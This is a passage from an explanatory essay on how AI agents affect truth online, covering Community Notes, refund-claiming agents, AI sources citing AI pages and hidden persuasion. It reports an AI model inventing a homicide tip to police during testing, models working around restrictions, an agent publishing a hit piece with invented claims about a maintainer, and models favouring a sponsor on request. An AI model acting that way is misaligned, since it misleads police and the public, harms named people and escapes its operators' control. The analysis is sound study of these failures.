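Raters can also manipulate the rating system. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that when a quarter of raters coordinated against certain notes, the average helpfulness of the targeted notes that still appeared fell by more than half. A few AI writers also now supply so many of the notes that if one of them overlooks a subject, false posts about it could go uncorrected.

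Despite these limits, Community Notes gives people a reason not to post falsehoods. Another study cited by Miller and colleagues found that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post. If AI note writers get more accurate notes displayed, and sooner, people will get less attention for false posts.

### Cancelling subscriptions and claiming refunds

Agents can also make it less profitable for companies to obstruct customers, by doing the tedious work that companies expect customers to give up on. Suppose a florist owes a $12 refund on each of 1,000 late deliveries, but the claim form is so long that only one customer in five completes it. The florist pays $2,400 instead of $12,000. If half the customers have agents that always claim, it pays $7,200 and has more reason to promise delivery times it can keep.

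The closest evidence for this effect comes from Huang and Xiao's simulated car rental market, where assistants led firms to move some hidden charges into the advertised price. But when firms allowed cancellation only by phone, most of the assistants' attempts to cancel failed. Obstruction was also the most effective dark pattern against agents in DECEPTICON, so companies may be able to keep profiting from obstruction for a while by choosing barriers that agents handle badly. Laws that require cancelling to be as easy as signing up would help agents as well as people.

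Making claims easy to file could also encourage false ones. If agents started requesting refunds for flowers that had arrived on time, florists would have a legitimate reason to ask for more proof, and honest customers would face a longer form again.

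## False statements that agents put online themselves

Agents that audit websites and correct posts improve the web only if agents add fewer false statements than they correct. This balance is hard to measure because nobody can count a false statement until someone notices it. In July 2026, an agent sent the police a made-up witness statement, and nobody noticed for ten weeks.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

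Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, on live websites. The model had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department asks the public for information about unsolved killings. It filled in and submitted the form for one of the killings.

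In a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic's Claude model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near a street that the page mentioned. But the page didn't describe the killer, as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields blank.

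The task itself probably explains most of this. The model had no tip to report, so the honest course was to leave the tip form blank. But an agent told to perform a task on the page may treat a blank form as a failure and a plausible answer as a success, even if it has no intention of misleading the police.

Anthropic's instructions didn't prevent the false tip. They barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but not from sending ordinary forms. The model gave no name and opened no account. Whether a false tip counts as destructive depends on what a detective does with it, which the model couldn't determine from the page. A rule against stating anything the model didn't know to be true would have covered the case more clearly.

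The same thing could happen on a florist's website. An agent testing the site might reach the review form and praise a bouquet it never received. The florist would then have a fake review that it hadn't paid for or wanted.

### Ten weeks without anyone noticing

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police then found the tip under spam in the website's records, where it had stayed without anyone forwarding it to investigators.

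The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before police were warned, so faster reporting could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. The larger failure was that nobody was checking what the model had sent. The spam filter kept the tip away from detectives, but that was partly luck. Spam filters don't check whether a tip is true, and one with a name and phone number might have got through.

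Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. That seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, since no detective read it. Anthropic nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training, and police officials met its representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

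Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip fits this description less well because no restriction blocked the model from using the form. Training a model to respect restrictions may therefore not be enough to stop it from inventing an answer to fill in a form.

Cutting off internet access protects other people's websites from Anthropic's tests, but it can't work for customers' agents, which have to submit forms to be useful. Their mistakes may also be harder to find, because Anthropic could search its own test logs, while a customer may never look at what an agent typed. If 3 million people each have an agent fill in one form a week, and it invents something in one form in 10,000, it submits 300 false statements a week.

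### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, proposed a change to make the code of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project had set that task aside for human contributors. The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping.

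In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that an AI agent researched his past work to make him look like a hypocrite, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the post or reading it before publication. The operator had given the agent a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. If this account is accurate, nobody asked for an attack on Shambaugh, but the instructions made one more likely. But the operator has a reason to deny responsibility, and outsiders can't fully check the story.

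False statements that agents post on their own are harder to deter than propaganda, which people publish on purpose, because an operator can say that the agent acted alone, and the agent has no money or reputation to lose. Holding operators responsible for whatever their agents publish would give them a reason to read it first. On X, human raters already have to approve AI-written corrections before the public sees them.

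The incident also led to a second set of false statements when the technology site Ars Technica covered it in an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site then retracted the article. Shambaugh also worried about what an AI system that found the agent's post would tell a future employer who asked about him.

### How often AI answers cite AI-written pages

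That worry depends on whether AI systems use pages that other AI systems wrote, and they often do. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search services 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment. The services cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them. The detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

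| Service | Average number of sources per answer | Share of sources flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly two AI-written sources in a typical Copilot answer and about one in an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. ChatGPT's 7.3% is probably too low, because the calculation includes pages whose text the researchers couldn't read.

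The overall figure may be too low as well. Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts that the researchers had generated with recent models. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, assuming AI wrote all of them. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited and never flagged a human one, the true figure would be about 23%. The figure could also be too high, because people now often use AI to tidy up their own writing, and a detector may not be able to distinguish the result from a page that AI wrote alone. The test didn't measure this kind of error, since its human texts dated from before 2022.

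AI-written pages can be accurate, and the audit didn't check whether these were. The flagged pages could include both careful and invented summaries of medical studies. So the 16% shows how much opportunity there is for errors to pass from one AI system to another, but not how many do.

These pages would be hard to remove with a list of bad websites. The 25 websites that the services cited most accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Of the 1,754 websites with at least one flagged page, two thirds had exactly one. Some flagged pages were on respectable sites, including a US government archive of medical papers. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages and found no statement on any of them that AI had helped to write it.

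Factually was one of the larger sources, with 28 flagged pages. Its homepage calls it an "AI-powered research tool" and warns that accuracy is hard, but someone who sees only a citation to it in a chatbot's answer probably won't take that into account.

### How one system's error becomes another's source

Suppose a florist doesn't deliver on Sundays, but an AI system writes a local guide that says it does. A second system uses the guide to write a list of florists that deliver on Sundays. A search agent then finds two differently worded pages that agree. The tests of planted pages showed that agents tend to mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. The agent's answer may become a third page if its user publishes it.

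A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Assume that AI systems write all new pages about the florist, and base each one on an existing page chosen at random. They turn a true statement into a false one with probability *e*, and catch and correct a false one with probability *c*. If a share *x* of existing pages is false, the probability that a new page is false is:

*x* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *x*) × *e*

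The share stops changing when this equals *x*, which happens at *x* = *e*/(*e* + *c*). The final share doesn't depend on how many pages were false at the start, so the error becomes common even if every original page was correct.

Bi and colleagues measured checking rates of about 2% without a warning and 17% with one, which give a rough idea of *c*. If *e* is 2%, half of all pages eventually become false when *c* is 2%, but only about 11% do when *c* is 17%. Better checking can therefore greatly reduce the share of false pages, even when it still misses most errors.

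On the real web, unlike in this example, people still write most of the pages that AI systems cite. A customer who has ordered from the florist on a Sunday can add a page that doesn't depend on any of the others. But checking gets harder as copies of a false statement accumulate, because an agent that looks for a second source is more likely to find another copy. The risk is therefore greatest for subjects that people write little about, such as a local shop or a volunteer programmer.

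The Philadelphia tip couldn't spread in this way because it went into private police records. A false review or blog post can.

### Hidden persuasion in conversations

People also worry that AI systems will influence users without publishing anything, by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. How worrying this is depends partly on whether hidden persuasion works better than open persuasion, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

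A chatbot that argues openly for a policy can spend a whole conversation on it, while one that hides its aim has to wait for the subject to come up or steer users towards it, which they would be more likely to notice.

Even a small shift in opinion could matter if a very popular chatbot produced it nationwide just before a close vote. But if open persuasion changed people's opinions more than hidden persuasion did, anyone able to run such a campaign would have a reason to disclose it, although they could still use false claims.

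Hidden influence may be easier over purchases than over views on economic policy, because many people already have a view on policy but few have one on which of two unfamiliar florists is better. If the user has left the choice to the agent, it can favour a sponsor without changing the user's mind. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, a mild request from the company was enough to make most models favour its sponsor.
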